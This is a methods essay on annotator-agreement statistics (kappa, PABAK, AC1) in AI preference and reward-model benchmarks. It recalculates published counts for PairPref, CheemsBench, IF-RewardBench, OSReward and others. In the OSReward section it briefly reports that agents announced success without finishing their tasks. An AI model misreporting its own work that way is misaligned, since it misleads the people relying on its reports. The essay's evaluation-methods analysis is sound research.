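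Annotators can disagree consistently without having different preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, in *Position*, a paper on training chatbots with human feedback, point out that people often interpret the same question differently or make up a preference on the spot. They argue that researchers should establish what the answers measure before deciding how to combine them. PrefDisco's definition of relevance is open to different interpretations because almost any attribute "could" change an explanation for some user. One student may have said yes to anything conceivable, while another said yes only to what seemed likely. Asking the students to explain a sample of their split votes would have helped distinguish a vague question from a real difference of opinion.

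### The figures to print

Readers most need to know how many items had each vote split, counted against the key. The table below gives two invented results for 400 attributes and three annotators. In both, the annotators are unanimous on 239 attributes and split on 161, as PrefDisco's kappa implies if votes are balanced.

| | Good key | Doubtful key |
|---|---|---|
| All three votes match the key | 225 | 159 |
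| Two votes match | 120 | 100 |
| One vote matches | 41 | 61 |
| No vote matches | 14 | 80 |
| Mean annotator accuracy | 79.7% | 61.5% |
| Majority-vote accuracy | 86% | 65% |
| Difficulty floor | 3.5% | 20% |
| Agreement with the panel's own majority | 87% | 87% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The first four rows are enough to calculate everything below them except kappa, which also depends on how many votes each label received. For PrefDisco, separate counts for the attributes pre-selected as relevant and as irrelevant would supply that information, so eight numbers would be enough to check every figure. A paper can report such counts in one sentence, as Peng and colleagues did for the HEART-Bench audit.

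A paper should also name both sides of each comparison, as in "The majority of three annotators matched the pre-selected label on 259 of 400 attributes." Readers cannot mistake this for a statement about how often the annotators agreed with one another.

A paper should give a margin of error that reflects how the attributes were sampled. PrefDisco's 400 attributes come from only 20 scenarios, and a student who misreads one scenario may misjudge many of its 20 attributes. Treating the 400 as independent would probably make the margin too narrow. Resampling whole scenarios with replacement and recalculating the figures each time would give a more realistic one.

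## PairPref and near-perfect agreement with a kappa of zero

Lu and colleagues published many of the counts that *PrefDisco* does not report, so readers can see how the votes produced most of the kappas. Two annotators checked PairPref and agreed on at least 97.75% of judgments for each of four questions, but kappa was 0.985 for one, 0 for another, slightly negative for a third and undefined for the fourth.

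PairPref tests whether a model applies a preference only where it fits. Each pair keeps the preference, the request and four candidate replies the same and changes only the situation. In one pair, the user wants food spicy enough to numb the mouth and asks what to order at a noodle place. In the first situation, the user isn't sharing the bowl. In the second, the person sharing it has been hiccuping after eating the table sauce. The four replies are to order a hot pot with extra chillies at the highest spice level, order a lighter hot pot at medium spice, order a mild beef noodle soup, or check whether a restaurant still delivers. A model succeeds if it picks the spiciest dish in the first situation and either of the milder dishes in the second.

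### What the annotators judged

The human check covered 200 pairs, including at least one for each of the benchmark's 45 preferences. Before the check, Lu and colleagues revised 112 situations in 107 of the pairs but left the preferences, requests and replies unchanged. The two annotators worked independently, from sheets that shuffled the situations and replies and hid the original labels and the automated judgments.

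For each of the 400 situations, the annotators judged whether the preference should guide the answer, whether it was still valid, and whether the request was natural and answerable. They also checked that the two situations in each pair made a controlled comparison, and they ticked every reply they found acceptable. The published figures use their votes before any adjudication.

| Question | Judgments | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
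|---|---|---|---|
| Does the preference apply here? | 400 | 99.25% | 0.985 |
| Is the preference still valid? | 400 | 100% | undefined |
| Is the request natural and answerable? | 400 | 97.75% | −0.010 |
| Is the pair a controlled comparison? | 200 | 99.50% | 0.000 |
| Is this reply acceptable? | 1,580 | 87.72% | 0.728 |

### Where the kappas come from

Cohen's kappa has the same form as Fleiss' but calculates chance agreement from each annotator's own habits. If the first annotator says yes to a share $p_1$ of the items and the second to a share $p_2$, chance agreement is

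$$P_e = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

On whether the request was answerable, one annotator accepted 397 situations and the other 394. Their three and six rejections fell on different situations, so they disagreed on nine and agreed on 391, or 97.75%. Two people who said yes that often, but at random, would agree slightly more:

$$P_e = 0.9925 \times 0.985 + 0.0075 \times 0.015 = 0.9777$$

$$\kappa = \frac{0.9775 - 0.9777}{1 - 0.9777} \approx -0.010$$

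(The last step uses unrounded values.) Kappa depends almost entirely here on where the nine rejections fell. If the annotators had rejected one situation in common, with the same totals, kappa would have been 0.21. If they had shared all three of the first annotator's rejections, it would have been 0.66, although raw agreement would have risen only to 99.25%. These figures are calculated from the published counts.

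Two annotators judged whether each of 200 pairs was a controlled comparison. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of the pairs. Chance agreement is also 99.5%, because an annotator who always says yes agrees with the other exactly as often as the other says yes. Kappa is therefore zero. It would still be zero if the second annotator had accepted only 120 pairs, because kappa measures whether two annotators' answers vary together, and the first annotator's answers didn't vary.

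Both annotators judged every preference still valid. Observed and chance agreement are then both 100%, and the formula gives zero divided by zero.

Each pair was meant to contain one situation where the preference applied and one where it didn't, so the labels for this question split about evenly and chance agreement was about 50%. With three disagreements in 400, kappa was $(0.9925 - 0.5)/0.5 = 0.985$. With nine disagreements, as there were about answerability, it would still have been about 0.955.

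Fleiss' kappa would have given nearly the same results. It pools the annotators' votes before calculating chance agreement, which makes it the same as Scott's pi when there are two annotators. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives the formulas for chance agreement with and without pooling, and subtracting one from the other shows that pooling raises chance agreement by $(p_1-p_2)^2/2$. This changes kappa from −0.010 to −0.011 for answerability and from 0 to −0.0025 for the controlled comparisons.

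### One or two unanimous rejections can decide the result

A study with more than two annotators shows the same effect. *MARCH* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of ambiguous questions that take several steps to answer. Annotators checked 60 of its items by answering three yes-or-no questions about each. Average agreement was 98.9% on whether the long answer matched the short answers it was supposed to combine, but Fleiss' kappa was −0.006. Average agreement was also 98.9% on whether the clarified questions resolved the ambiguity, but kappa was 0.851.

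The votes behind these figures can be worked out from the published agreement rates. The paper describes five annotators, but the rates fit three votes per item:

| Question | Items with three "no" votes | Items with one "no" vote | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the question ambiguous in the stated way? | 1 | 2 | 0.589 |
| Do the clarified questions resolve the ambiguity? | 2 | 1 | 0.851 |
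| Does the long answer match the short answers? | 0 | 1 | −0.006 |

The difference between kappas of 0.851 and −0.006 comes entirely from two items that all three annotators rejected. Park and colleagues argue that the low value doesn't reflect real disagreement, and they are right that one "no" among 180 votes is very little disagreement.

Their main text, however, gives a kappa of 0.95 for the same question about long answers and doesn't explain the conflict. That kappa is also inconsistent with the approval rates printed beside it. With five annotators and 20 items for each of the three types of ambiguity, those rates correspond to three, three and two "no" votes. No item could therefore have received "no" votes from all five annotators, and kappa could not have exceeded 0.42.

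### When unbalanced labels are a poor excuse

Unbalanced labels lower kappa, but they don't explain every low kappa on unbalanced data. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026), four AI judges labeled answers to legal questions. Kappa is calculated the same way for AI judges as for human annotators. On whether an answer was faithful to the documents supplied, raw agreement was 84.3%, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.379. The paper points out that 86% of the answers had the same label, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

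Chance agreement was high, at 74.7%, for both faithfulness and legal correctness, but kappa for correctness was 0.771. Kappa was lower for faithfulness because the judges disagreed about it more often, on 15.7% of comparisons against 5.8% for correctness. This may be partly because faithfulness had four possible labels and correctness only two.

This mattered because Franzone and colleagues built the benchmark's preference pairs from the labels. When they rebuilt the pairs from the independent judges' labels, 91.7% kept their preferred answer. Most of those pairs depended only on whether a model had tried to answer, which the judges rarely disputed. Among the 263 pairs that depended on faithfulness, correctness or completeness, only about 62% (calculated from the published counts) kept their preferred answer. Few of the others reversed, so most presumably became ties.

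*From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, also attributes a kappa of −0.11 for the form of its summaries to unbalanced ratings. This explanation is partly right, and no two ratings differed by more than one point. But the raters agreed exactly on only 78.6% of the summaries.

### A fault of the measure or a fair warning?

Statisticians have argued about this since at least 1990, often under the name "kappa paradox". *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, both saying yes for 52 and no for one, and kappa was 0.18. In an altered version of the data with 27 shared yeses and 26 shared noes, kappa was 0.77, although the number of disagreements was the same.

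Critics of kappa say that it counts informed agreement as chance agreement. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains that two raters who accept nearly every case may have correctly recognised that nearly every case is good, but kappa can't account for this. The objection applies to PairPref because a model screened the requests for naturalness before they were sampled, so annotators should have accepted almost all of them.

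Some developers therefore leave kappa out. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic guidance from language models in India, reports a coefficient called PABAK for its check of translations, because the validators accepted nearly everything. With $k$ labels and observed agreement $P_o$,

$$\text{PABAK} = \frac{kP_o - 1}{k - 1}$$

PABAK is Brennan and Prediger's coefficient under another name, with chance agreement fixed at $1/k$. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of AI judges, reports PABAK and Gwet's AC1 on deliberately unbalanced samples. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the formula for AC1, in which chance agreement between two labels is $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of votes for one of them. As one label's share approaches one, chance agreement falls towards zero in AC1 but rises towards one in kappa. On PairPref's answerability question, PABAK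 would be 0.955 and AC1 would be 0.977.

*Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), which compares how OpenAI's and Anthropic's models fail at commercial recommendations, takes the opposite view and calls its kappa of 0.29 "more honest" than the raw agreement figure. The two sets of failures received the same classification 95.1% of the time, but about 96% of each set belonged to one category, so the agreement expected by chance was 93.0%.

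PairPref's controlled-comparison question shows why this view deserves weight. If the annotator who accepted all 200 pairs had ticked "yes" without reading any of them, agreement would still be 99.5% and PABAK would still be 0.99. Neither figure can distinguish a careful annotator from a careless one if there is almost nothing to reject.

The two sides are mostly answering different questions. A kappa near zero is no evidence that PairPref's requests are bad, since each annotator accepted at least 98.5% of them. But the sample can't show that the annotators would have recognised a bad request, and the nine rejections are slight evidence that they applied different standards. Their score of 0.985 on whether the preference applied makes careless reading unlikely, though it doesn't show that they agreed on what makes a request answerable.

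Developers can get the missing evidence by changing the sample, but not by changing the measure. They could add some deliberately unanswerable requests and check whether both annotators reject them. Where possible, they could also ask annotators to choose between options instead of approving an item. If two responses are shuffled, each position gets about half the votes even when annotators nearly always prefer the keyed response, so the labels stay balanced.

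### What to report beside kappa

When two annotators answer a yes-or-no question, readers can calculate any agreement coefficient from four counts. For answerability, both annotators accepted 391 situations, only the first rejected three, only the second rejected six, and both rejected none.

The counts also give a separate agreement rate for each label, which is the share of its votes that the other annotator matched. The rate is 98.9% for "answerable" (782 of 791 votes) and 0% for "not answerable" (none of nine). Together, these rates show the wide agreement on good requests and the lack of any on bad ones, which a single coefficient can't do. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends checking kappa for each category, which is useful with three or more labels, but with two, Fleiss' kappa is the same for both.

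Raw agreement should be reported alongside kappa too. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports both to distinguish inconsistent judging from the effect of unbalanced labels. Landis and Koch's verbal scale is a bad fit for PABAK. *RupeeBias* uses it to call its PABAK values "almost perfect", but on a yes-or-no question any raw agreement above 90% fits that description, even when two people each say yes at random 96% of the time.

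### High agreement on the wrong label

The kappa of 0.985 on whether the preference applied has a different limitation. For 180 pairs, both annotators agreed with the original labels that the preference applied in the intended situation and not in the other. For 16 pairs, both found the reverse. Kappa also counts these 16 as agreement, even though both annotators judged the original labels to be the wrong way round.

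All 16 were among the 107 revised pairs. The annotators confirmed the original direction of all 93 unchanged pairs but of only 87 revised ones (81%). The rewriting may have reversed some situations by accident, or Lu and colleagues may have chosen pairs for revision that were already doubtful. If so, the perfect result for the unchanged pairs overstates how good the original benchmark was.

Lu and colleagues kept the original labels and reported the reversals as cases for review, "not automatic relabeling". They note that adopting the revisions would mean updating the affected results. Because they scored models on the original collection, the reversals didn't change any model's score, but the 98% of revised-sample pairs with a clear contrast can't serve as an accuracy figure for the 1,227 pairs used to test them.

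### What "none acceptable" reveals

The annotators agreed less about the replies. Excluding five situations where someone was uncertain, they made the same decision on 87.7% of individual replies. They ticked exactly the same set of replies in only 62.0% of all 400 situations. Most of that drop occurs because all four decisions in a situation must match, which would happen 59% of the time if the decisions were independent and each had 87.7% agreement. The off-topic replies probably also inflated agreement. If both annotators always rejected them, they agreed on 83.6% of the other replies.

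An annotator could also leave every reply unticked to indicate that none was acceptable. Both annotators did so in 20 situations, and at least one did in 46, so they differed on 26 of the 400 situations and agreed on 93.5%. Fleiss' kappa, calculated from the published counts, is 0.57 because the annotators often rejected all the replies in the same situations. Kappa can therefore be respectable with unbalanced labels when annotators agree on the exceptions.

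Forcing annotators to choose a reply would have hidden these 20 situations. Where the preference shouldn't apply, PairPref counts either of two replies as correct, so an annotator could match the key by ruling out the off-topic reply and the one that follows the preference. Two annotators could score 100% on a situation in which neither would send the user any of the replies. In a benchmark with only one correct reply, their votes might instead scatter over several bad options, and the item would look difficult or subjective.

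The "I don't know" label that Boudoua and colleagues recommend would not have revealed the problem either, because an annotator can be sure that all four replies are bad. PairPref rightly kept uncertainty separate from the judgment that no reply is acceptable.

Letting annotators reject replies also exposed a weakness in many of the keyed replies. Both annotators judged that the preference applied in 183 of the 200 situations where it was supposed to, but both accepted the reply that followed the preference in only 157. In at least 26 situations, then, at least one annotator rejected that reply even though both agreed that the preference should guide the answer. A model that shared that annotator's judgment could lose a point there.

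One of the construction filters may have contributed. Lu and colleagues showed a model the request and the four replies without the preference or the situation, and excluded items if it picked the preference-following reply more than once in three tries. The filter was meant to remove items that a model could solve from the replies alone, but it may also have favoured items whose preference-following reply was unattractive in itself. The eight models tested chose that reply in 71 to 79% of the situations that called for it. Some of the misses may therefore reflect poor replies, although the human check can't establish how many because it used revised situations.

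Asking annotators to accept or reject replies also has a drawback, because people differ in how good a reply must be before they accept it. In 26 of the 46 situations, only one annotator rejected every reply, and that person may have been stricter than the others. Choosing the best reply doesn't require a shared standard of what is good enough. Annotators could first pick the best reply and then mark whether they would accept it. The first answer can be compared with the key, and the second identifies items where even the best available reply is bad. Distinguishing a hard item from one with a wrong key would still require further evidence.

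## Three reward-model benchmarks annotated in rounds

Three recent benchmarks for reward models used "rounds" or "phases" of annotation in different ways. CheemsBench, the Chinese benchmark from *Cheems*, had five rounds, each covering a different set of comparisons. Personalized RewardBench used its rounds to make repairs. In IF-RewardBench, second-phase annotators could see the first-phase judgments. To assess figures based on these annotations, readers need to know how many people judged the same item without seeing each other's answers.

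### CheemsBench: fifteen comparisons over ten pairs

CheemsBench has 2,492 prompts, 1,146 from public data sets and 1,346 from real users, with five responses to each. For each prompt, different annotators independently completed five tasks, each ranking three "adjacent" responses, with ties allowed. The published examples include a ranking of responses 1, 2 and 5, so the responses evidently form a circle in which 5 is next to 1. The five tasks are then 1-2-3, 2-3-4, 3-4-5, 4-5-1 and 5-1-2.

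Ranking three responses compares three pairs, so five tasks give 15 comparisons. Five responses form only ten pairs. Direct neighbours such as 1 and 2 appear together in two tasks, and the other pairs, such as 1 and 3, in one:

$$5 \times 2 + 5 \times 1 = 15$$

The five rounds therefore produced only one or two votes per pair, which is too few for majority voting. Kappa can be calculated only for the neighbouring pairs. The benchmark has 12,460 of these (calculated from the number of prompts), which is plenty for an agreement figure, but *Cheems* doesn't give one.

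*Cheems* describes a rule that two independent annotators "must achieve 90% agreement" on each prompt and discuss any discrepancies. The 90% figure is a target, and the paper doesn't report how often the annotators agreed before discussion.

### Turning contradictions into ties

Comparisons by different people can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. A reward model gives each response a single score, so if A scores above B and B above C, A must score above C. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a set of preferences only if they contain no cycle. If a benchmark counted all three preferences in a cycle like this as correct, every reward model would get at least one wrong.

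The algorithm in *Cheems* removes such cycles in four steps:

1. Draw a point for each response. For every comparison, draw an arrow from the preferred response to the other one. For a tie, draw arrows in both directions.
2. Look for a cycle, which is a path along the arrows that leads back to its starting point.
3. Merge all the responses in the cycle into one point, which keeps their arrows to and from the other responses. Repeat the search until no cycle is left.
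4. Give the top rank to the point that no arrow leads to, remove it, and continue with the rest. Merged responses share a rank.

In the paper's example, one annotator ranks response 1 above responses 2 and 3, which tie. Others rank 3 over 2 over 4, 1 over 5 over 4, and 1 over 2 over 5. Responses 2 and 3 merge because one annotator called them equal and another preferred 3. The example omits the remaining task. If its annotator ranked 3 over 4 over 5, responses 4 and 5 also merge, because two annotators ranked them in opposite orders. The result is 1 first, then 2 and 3 together, then 4 and 5 together, which matches the paper's diagram. CheemsBench scores a model only on the eight of ten pairs that still have a winner.

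Annotators compared every pair at least once, so the algorithm can always put the merged groups in a single order. Across the benchmark, 17,600 of 24,920 possible pairs kept a winner, or 71% (calculated from the published counts). Most of the others presumably became ties, though annotators also discarded some garbled responses.

### Is a contradiction a tie or a mistake?

Merging makes sense if people contradict each other mainly about responses of similar quality. *BlitzRank* (2026), which ranks search results with a language model and also merges cycles into ties, offers some support for this. When GPT-4.1 made the comparisons, documents in the same cycle had about 40% less variance in keyword-relevance scores than neighbouring groups of the same size. But those comparisons came from a model rather than people, and two documents can match a search equally well without being equally good.

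Other researchers treat cycles as mistakes. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) cleans up AI judges' preferences before training by removing the comparisons most prone to cycles. It argues that wrong comparisons appear in more cycles than correct ones. *TadA-Bench* (2026) ranks protein variants using 31 rounds of laboratory data and deletes the least reliable comparisons until no cycle remains. The size of the measured difference indicates how reliable each comparison is.

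The choice matters because merging can spread one mistake over several responses. Suppose the right order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and every comparison is correct except one, in which an annotator ranks 5 above 2. Because 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4, 4 beats 5 and 5 beats 2, the algorithm merges these four responses, and only the four pairs that include response 1 keep a winner. Deleting the wrong comparison would have restored the whole order. It would also have been easy to spot, because it is in all three cycles and no other comparison is in more than two.

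For a benchmark, merging is still the more cautious choice. It discards some good comparisons, but deletion could give a firm winner to a pair on which people are really divided. CheemsBench has only one or two votes per pair, which is little information for telling good comparisons from divided ones.

Neither method finds mistakes that are consistent with each other. If every annotator overrated long responses, the comparisons might contain no cycles even though the ranking was partly wrong.

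The same merging makes the paper's "conflict ratio" hard to interpret. *Cheems* compares the original annotations with the final rankings and reports a conflict ratio of 20.0% for public prompts and 21.6% for user prompts. The algorithm turns some preferences into ties but never reverses one, so the ratio presumably counts preferences that became ties. In the example with one mistake, the ratio would be nine out of 15, or 60%. It therefore isn't an error rate, and readers can't convert it into kappa.

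GPT-4o's ratios on the same prompts were higher, at 25.9% and 31.7%, which *Cheems* takes as a sign that people were more consistent. Part of the gap may come from the format, because GPT-4o compared responses two at a time and could contradict itself on any three, while a person who ranks three responses at once cannot.

The best evidence that the human rankings are informative comes from a test separate from the annotation. The developers used each of 26 reward models to pick the best of 32 responses to new prompts, then checked how good the picks were. Scores on CheemsBench predicted the quality of these picks better than scores on a version of the benchmark labelled by GPT-4o. This supports the rankings as a whole, though it can't show which individual pairs have the wrong winner.

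### Personalized RewardBench: rounds of repair

Each of the 2,830 instances in *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has a question and a list of points that matter to the user who asked it, both from an existing data set called LaMP-QA. Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that covered the points and another that deliberately avoided them. Ma, Gao and colleagues used the first as the key and did not ask annotators to choose between the two.

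Five annotators divided the instances among themselves. They scored each response from 1 to 5 for factual accuracy, relevance, helpfulness and coverage of the personal points, and wrote a criticism of any response they found unsatisfactory. In the first round, 156 instances (5.5%) needed a new version of one or both responses. The model wrote these new versions with the criticisms included in its instructions. A final checker reviewed them, and 26 instances went through a second round, after which the checker approved everything.

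If each response had one rater, as this division of labour implies, Fleiss' kappa doesn't exist, because one annotator can't form a pair. Setting $n = 1$ in the formula for agreement on an item gives

$$P_i = \frac{1 \times 0}{1 \times 0}$$

which is undefined. There is no majority vote either. Someone could call the only rater's opinion a "majority", but the resulting accuracy would just be mean annotator accuracy under another name.

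Mean annotator accuracy can be calculated from the published counts if a higher score for the keyed response on the personal points is treated as a vote for it. The raters scored the keyed response higher in 2,827 of 2,830 instances and gave equal scores in the other three, for an accuracy of 99.9%. But they worked from the same list of points that the model had used to write the responses, so they confirmed that the model had followed its instructions. Whether the user would prefer the keyed response depends on whether the list describes what the user wanted. For that, Ma and colleagues rely on an earlier check of LaMP-QA, in which the lists scored 4.9 out of 5.

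Gemini-3-Flash also matched the key at least 97.8% of the time in each subject area when it had the list. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that the pairs are clear and free of noise. This evidence has the same limitation as the human scores, and the model was also judging its own responses.

Having only one rater also weakens the claim that the two responses differ only in how well they suit the user. Across the three subject areas, average helpfulness was between 4.89 and 4.97 for the keyed responses but between 4.30 and 4.55 for the distractors. The distractors may have been less helpful, or a rater who had just seen that a response ignored all the personal points may have marked it down on everything else. A second rater who scored helpfulness without seeing the list of personal points could have distinguished between these explanations.

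### Why fewer complaints don't show that the keys are right

Of the 156 instances with problems, 26 apparently still had one after the first rewrite, or about one in six. This drop doesn't show that the error rate in the whole benchmark fell from 5.5% to 0.9%. The other 2,674 instances were left unchanged, each based on one rater's judgment.

The complaints also came from a different person. The checker reviewed revisions that the model had written to answer specific criticisms, and may have mainly checked whether it had fixed those problems. A stricter or more lenient checker would have produced a different number from the same responses.

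Problems that the original rater missed never entered the repair process. For example, if raters noticed 70% of the faulty instances and raised no false alarms, 156 complaints would imply about 67 more that nobody repaired. The share they actually noticed is unknown because nobody rated the same response twice.

Two independent raters would have made it possible to estimate how many faulty instances were missed. If each rater flagged 20 instances in a sample and ten of these were the same, each would have found half of what the other found, which suggests that each finds about half of all the faulty instances. The sample would then contain about 40, of which the two raters together found 30 and missed ten. This calculation, which ecologists also use to estimate animal populations, assumes that the raters work independently and that all faults are equally easy to notice. Some faults are harder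 to notice, so the true number of misses would probably be higher.

Repair is still useful because it removed responses that someone had found unsatisfactory, and the written criticisms gave the model specific problems to fix. But the complaints concerned the quality of individual responses, so a pair of well-written responses can still have the wrong one marked as better.

### IF-RewardBench: two phases with different comparisons

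*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI judges can tell how well a response follows instructions. It has 842 instructions, each with a checklist of about five constraints, such as a word limit or a required tone.

In the first phase, two annotators independently judged whether each response met each constraint. They agreed on 92% of the judgments, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67. An inspector then reviewed every response they disagreed on and about a third of the others, and settled the differences through discussion.

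Wen and colleagues derived preferences from the settled judgments. One response beats another only if it meets every constraint that the other meets and at least one more. If one response breaks only the word limit and the other only has the wrong tone, neither wins. This rule can't produce a cycle, because each winner meets more constraints than the response it beats, so the benchmark doesn't need an algorithm like the one in *Cheems*. However, the rule leaves many pairs unranked. Eight responses form 28 pairs, and an average of 10.9 per instruction ended up in the benchmark.

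In the second phase, annotators saw two responses together with the earlier judgments and the reasons for them. They corrected any judgments they thought wrong and decided whether the derived preference was correct and unambiguous. Wen and colleagues kept the 71.2% of preferences that both annotators accepted. For this phase they report 95% agreement and a kappa of 0.87.

These figures measure something different from the first measurement. The 92% is how often two annotators agreed with each other, while the 95% is how often the annotators agreed with the final judgments, which already included corrections from the same phase. An annotator who accepted every earlier judgment without reading the responses would have an agreement rate equal to the share of those judgments that the review left unchanged. The figures also imply that chance agreement fell from about 76% to about 62%, so the mix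 of labels changed. Lower chance agreement raises kappa even if annotators agree no more often than before.

The paper's main text reports both kappas in one sentence and describes them as indicating "almost perfect agreement". On the usual scale, that label fits only the 0.87, which comes from annotators who could see the earlier answers. The 0.67, which comes from annotators working independently, counts as "substantial".

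The 92% measures agreement on single constraints, not on preferences. Comparing two responses on the benchmark's average of 5.4 constraints takes about 11 judgments. If disagreements were independent, two annotators would match on all of them only about 41% of the time (calculated from the published agreement). Many of the mismatches wouldn't change which response wins, but high agreement on constraints doesn't guarantee high agreement on preferences.

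### A fresh team as a test of the key

The strongest check of IF-RewardBench is the human baseline reported with its model results. Wen and colleagues gave the same responses to annotators and inspectors who had not worked on the benchmark. These people followed the first-phase procedure without seeing the earlier answers, so their judgments can be compared with the benchmark's answer key.

The paper reports its results as F1 scores. For each label, the F1 score is the same as the agreement rate in the PairPref example, which is the share of votes for that label that the other side matched. Averaged over the benchmark, the new team and the key matched on 92% of "followed" judgments but only 74% of "not followed" ones. The lower agreement matters because the benchmark is mainly meant to test whether judges notice broken constraints.

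For preferences, the paper uses Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair the same way and −1 if they order every pair the opposite way. The new team scored 0.755 against the key. If there were no ties, this would mean that the two agreed on the order of about 88% of pairs. Some of the disagreements will be mistakes by the new team, and others may be label errors in the key.

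This baseline also helps interpret the model scores. Gemini-3-Pro, the best model in the original test, scored 0.609. A newer model that scored well above 0.755 might be better than the new team at applying the instructions, or it might have learned the habits of the people who wrote the key. To find out which, someone would have to look at the items on which the model and the new team differ.

### OSReward: independent labels, then two reviews

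In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked people to label recordings of AI agents using a computer by whether the agent completed its task. Like a preference benchmark, it tests whether reward models reproduce human verdicts, but each verdict is about a single recording rather than a pair of responses.

Three annotators independently labelled each of 1,128 recordings and had to write down their reasons. They were unanimous on 75%. Two senior reviewers discussed the other 282 and reached a verdict on each. The review also led to the removal of 109 recordings with quality problems, which left 1,019.

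With three annotators and two labels, a unanimous share of 0.75 gives a pairwise agreement of $(1 + 2 \times 0.75)/3 = 0.833$, which matches the reported 83.3%. The reported Krippendorff's alpha of 0.797 is a "calibrated" value. Chance agreement between two labels is at least 50%, so the ordinary coefficient could be no higher than about 0.67, and the 0.797 isn't comparable with ordinary kappas from other papers.

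Sun and colleagues then re-examined 373 candidates for a harder subset, most of them recordings the annotators had disagreed on. They kept 284 and corrected 18 wrong labels, or 4.8% of the candidates, even though three annotators had already labeled these recordings and most had also had a senior review.

The error rate is probably lower among the other recordings, since the candidates were unusually hard. But a unanimous verdict was final unless the recording became a candidate, so a mistake shared by all three annotators could escape review, as in the HEART-Bench audit. The AI judges' most common error was to accept a run where the agent announced success without finishing the task. A convincing announcement could mislead all three annotators too. Rechecking a random sample of unanimous recordings would show how often this happens.

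### Which claim each design supports

| Benchmark | People who independently judged the same thing | Claim that the design supports |
|---|---|---|
| CheemsBench | Two for half of the pairs, one for the rest | Each prompt has a ranking without contradictions |
| Personalized RewardBench | One | Responses that a rater found unsatisfactory were repaired |
| IF-RewardBench | Two for each constraint, then a new team | Independent people mostly confirm the key, but less often where it marks a constraint as broken |
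| OSReward | Three for each recording | Three independent people agreed on most verdicts, and reviewers settled the rest |

Only IF-RewardBench compares its finished answer key with answers from people who did not help make it. OSReward collects three labels that are independent of each other, but it uses them to make its key. PersonaFeedback likewise makes its key from its evaluators' votes.

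## Why agreement rises or falls from one round to the next

IF-RewardBench reports two kappas, and the higher one came from annotators who could see earlier judgments. Agreement can also rise because the guidelines get clearer, the annotators improve, or the new items are easier to agree on. Few preference benchmarks publish kappa for each round, so most evidence on these causes comes from annotation studies of other tasks.

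| Cause of a rise | Check that detects it |
|---|---|
| Clearer guidelines | New annotators label fresh items with only the written guidelines |
| Better annotators | The same annotators label the same items before and after the main work, or fixed control items throughout |
| A different mix of items | Every round includes a fixed set of items, and the paper gives the label shares for each round |
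| Copying or yielding | New annotators label the same items without seeing earlier votes |

### A different mix of items

In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, Liu, Wang and Shi (2026) had three research assistants listen to clips from city council meetings and label each speaker as an official or a member of the public.

| Round | Speakers | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 234 | 0.534 |
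| 4 | 166 | 0.525 |
| 5 | 273 | 0.862 |
| 6 | 199 | 0.744 |
| 7 | 294 | 0.844 |
| 8 (excluded) | 185 | 0.511 |
| 9 | 275 | 0.868 |
| 10 | 229 | 0.748 |
| 11 | 314 | 0.662 |

Liu and colleagues credit the rise after round 4 to better guidelines. But from round 5 on, they also deliberately picked meetings with more public comment. Members of the public made up 15.6% of the speakers in the early development data and 39.3% in the final validation set. More balanced labels raise kappa even if annotators are no more accurate.

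A simple model gives an idea of how much. Suppose the assistants err independently and each is right with probability $p$ about both kinds of speaker. If a share $\pi$ of the speakers are members of the public, then

$$\kappa = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)(2p-1)^2}{q(1-q)}, \qquad q = \pi p + (1-\pi)(1-p)$$

where $q$ is the share of votes for "member of the public". With $\pi$ at 15.6%, a kappa of 0.53 implies that each assistant was right about 91% of the time. The same assistants would have a kappa of 0.67 with $\pi$ at 39.3%. The six later rounds averaged 0.79, so the mix of speakers could account for about half of the rise. This is a rough estimate, because the paper doesn't give the shares for each round and the early rounds also included speakers from the main cities.

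Kappa then fell from 0.868 to 0.662 over the last three rounds, which better guidelines don't explain. With about 300 speakers in a round, the standard error of kappa is around 0.03, so the fall is too large to be due to chance unless errors were heavily concentrated in a few meetings.

Liu and colleagues excluded round 8 because of its low kappa, although round 4's was barely higher. Including round 8 would lower the average from 0.72 to 0.70. The difference is small here, but dropping rounds for low agreement always raises the average agreement.

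Changing the items can also lower agreement. In *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025), agreement fell from "substantial" to "moderate" in the third round, then rose to "almost perfect" in the fourth. The paper attributes the drop to the third round's more open-ended survey answers, which is plausible. A shift in label shares couldn't have caused the drop by raising chance agreement, because the paper used Brennan and Prediger's coefficient, in which chance agreement doesn't depend on label shares.

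### Clearer guidelines

*You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied psychological defences, such as denial or humour, in conversations where people sought emotional support. Two annotators sorted each message from the person seeking help into one of nine categories. They trained on four batches of ten dialogues and met after each batch to discuss disagreements and update the guidelines. Kappa fell from 0.496 in the first batch to 0.426 in the second, then rose to 0.642 in the third and 0.667 in the fourth.

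Each batch had only about 115 messages, which gives a standard error of about 0.065 (calculated from the label shares in the finished data set). Chance could therefore explain the dip in the second batch, which followed a simplification of the procedure, and the last small rise, but it probably doesn't explain the jump from 0.426 to 0.642.

In the main annotation of 200 dialogues, kappa was 0.639, so the improvement seems to have lasted. However, both annotators now saw suggestions from the same AI system, which may have led them to choose the same labels more often. Labelling a sample of messages without the suggestions would show how much the suggestions affected agreement.

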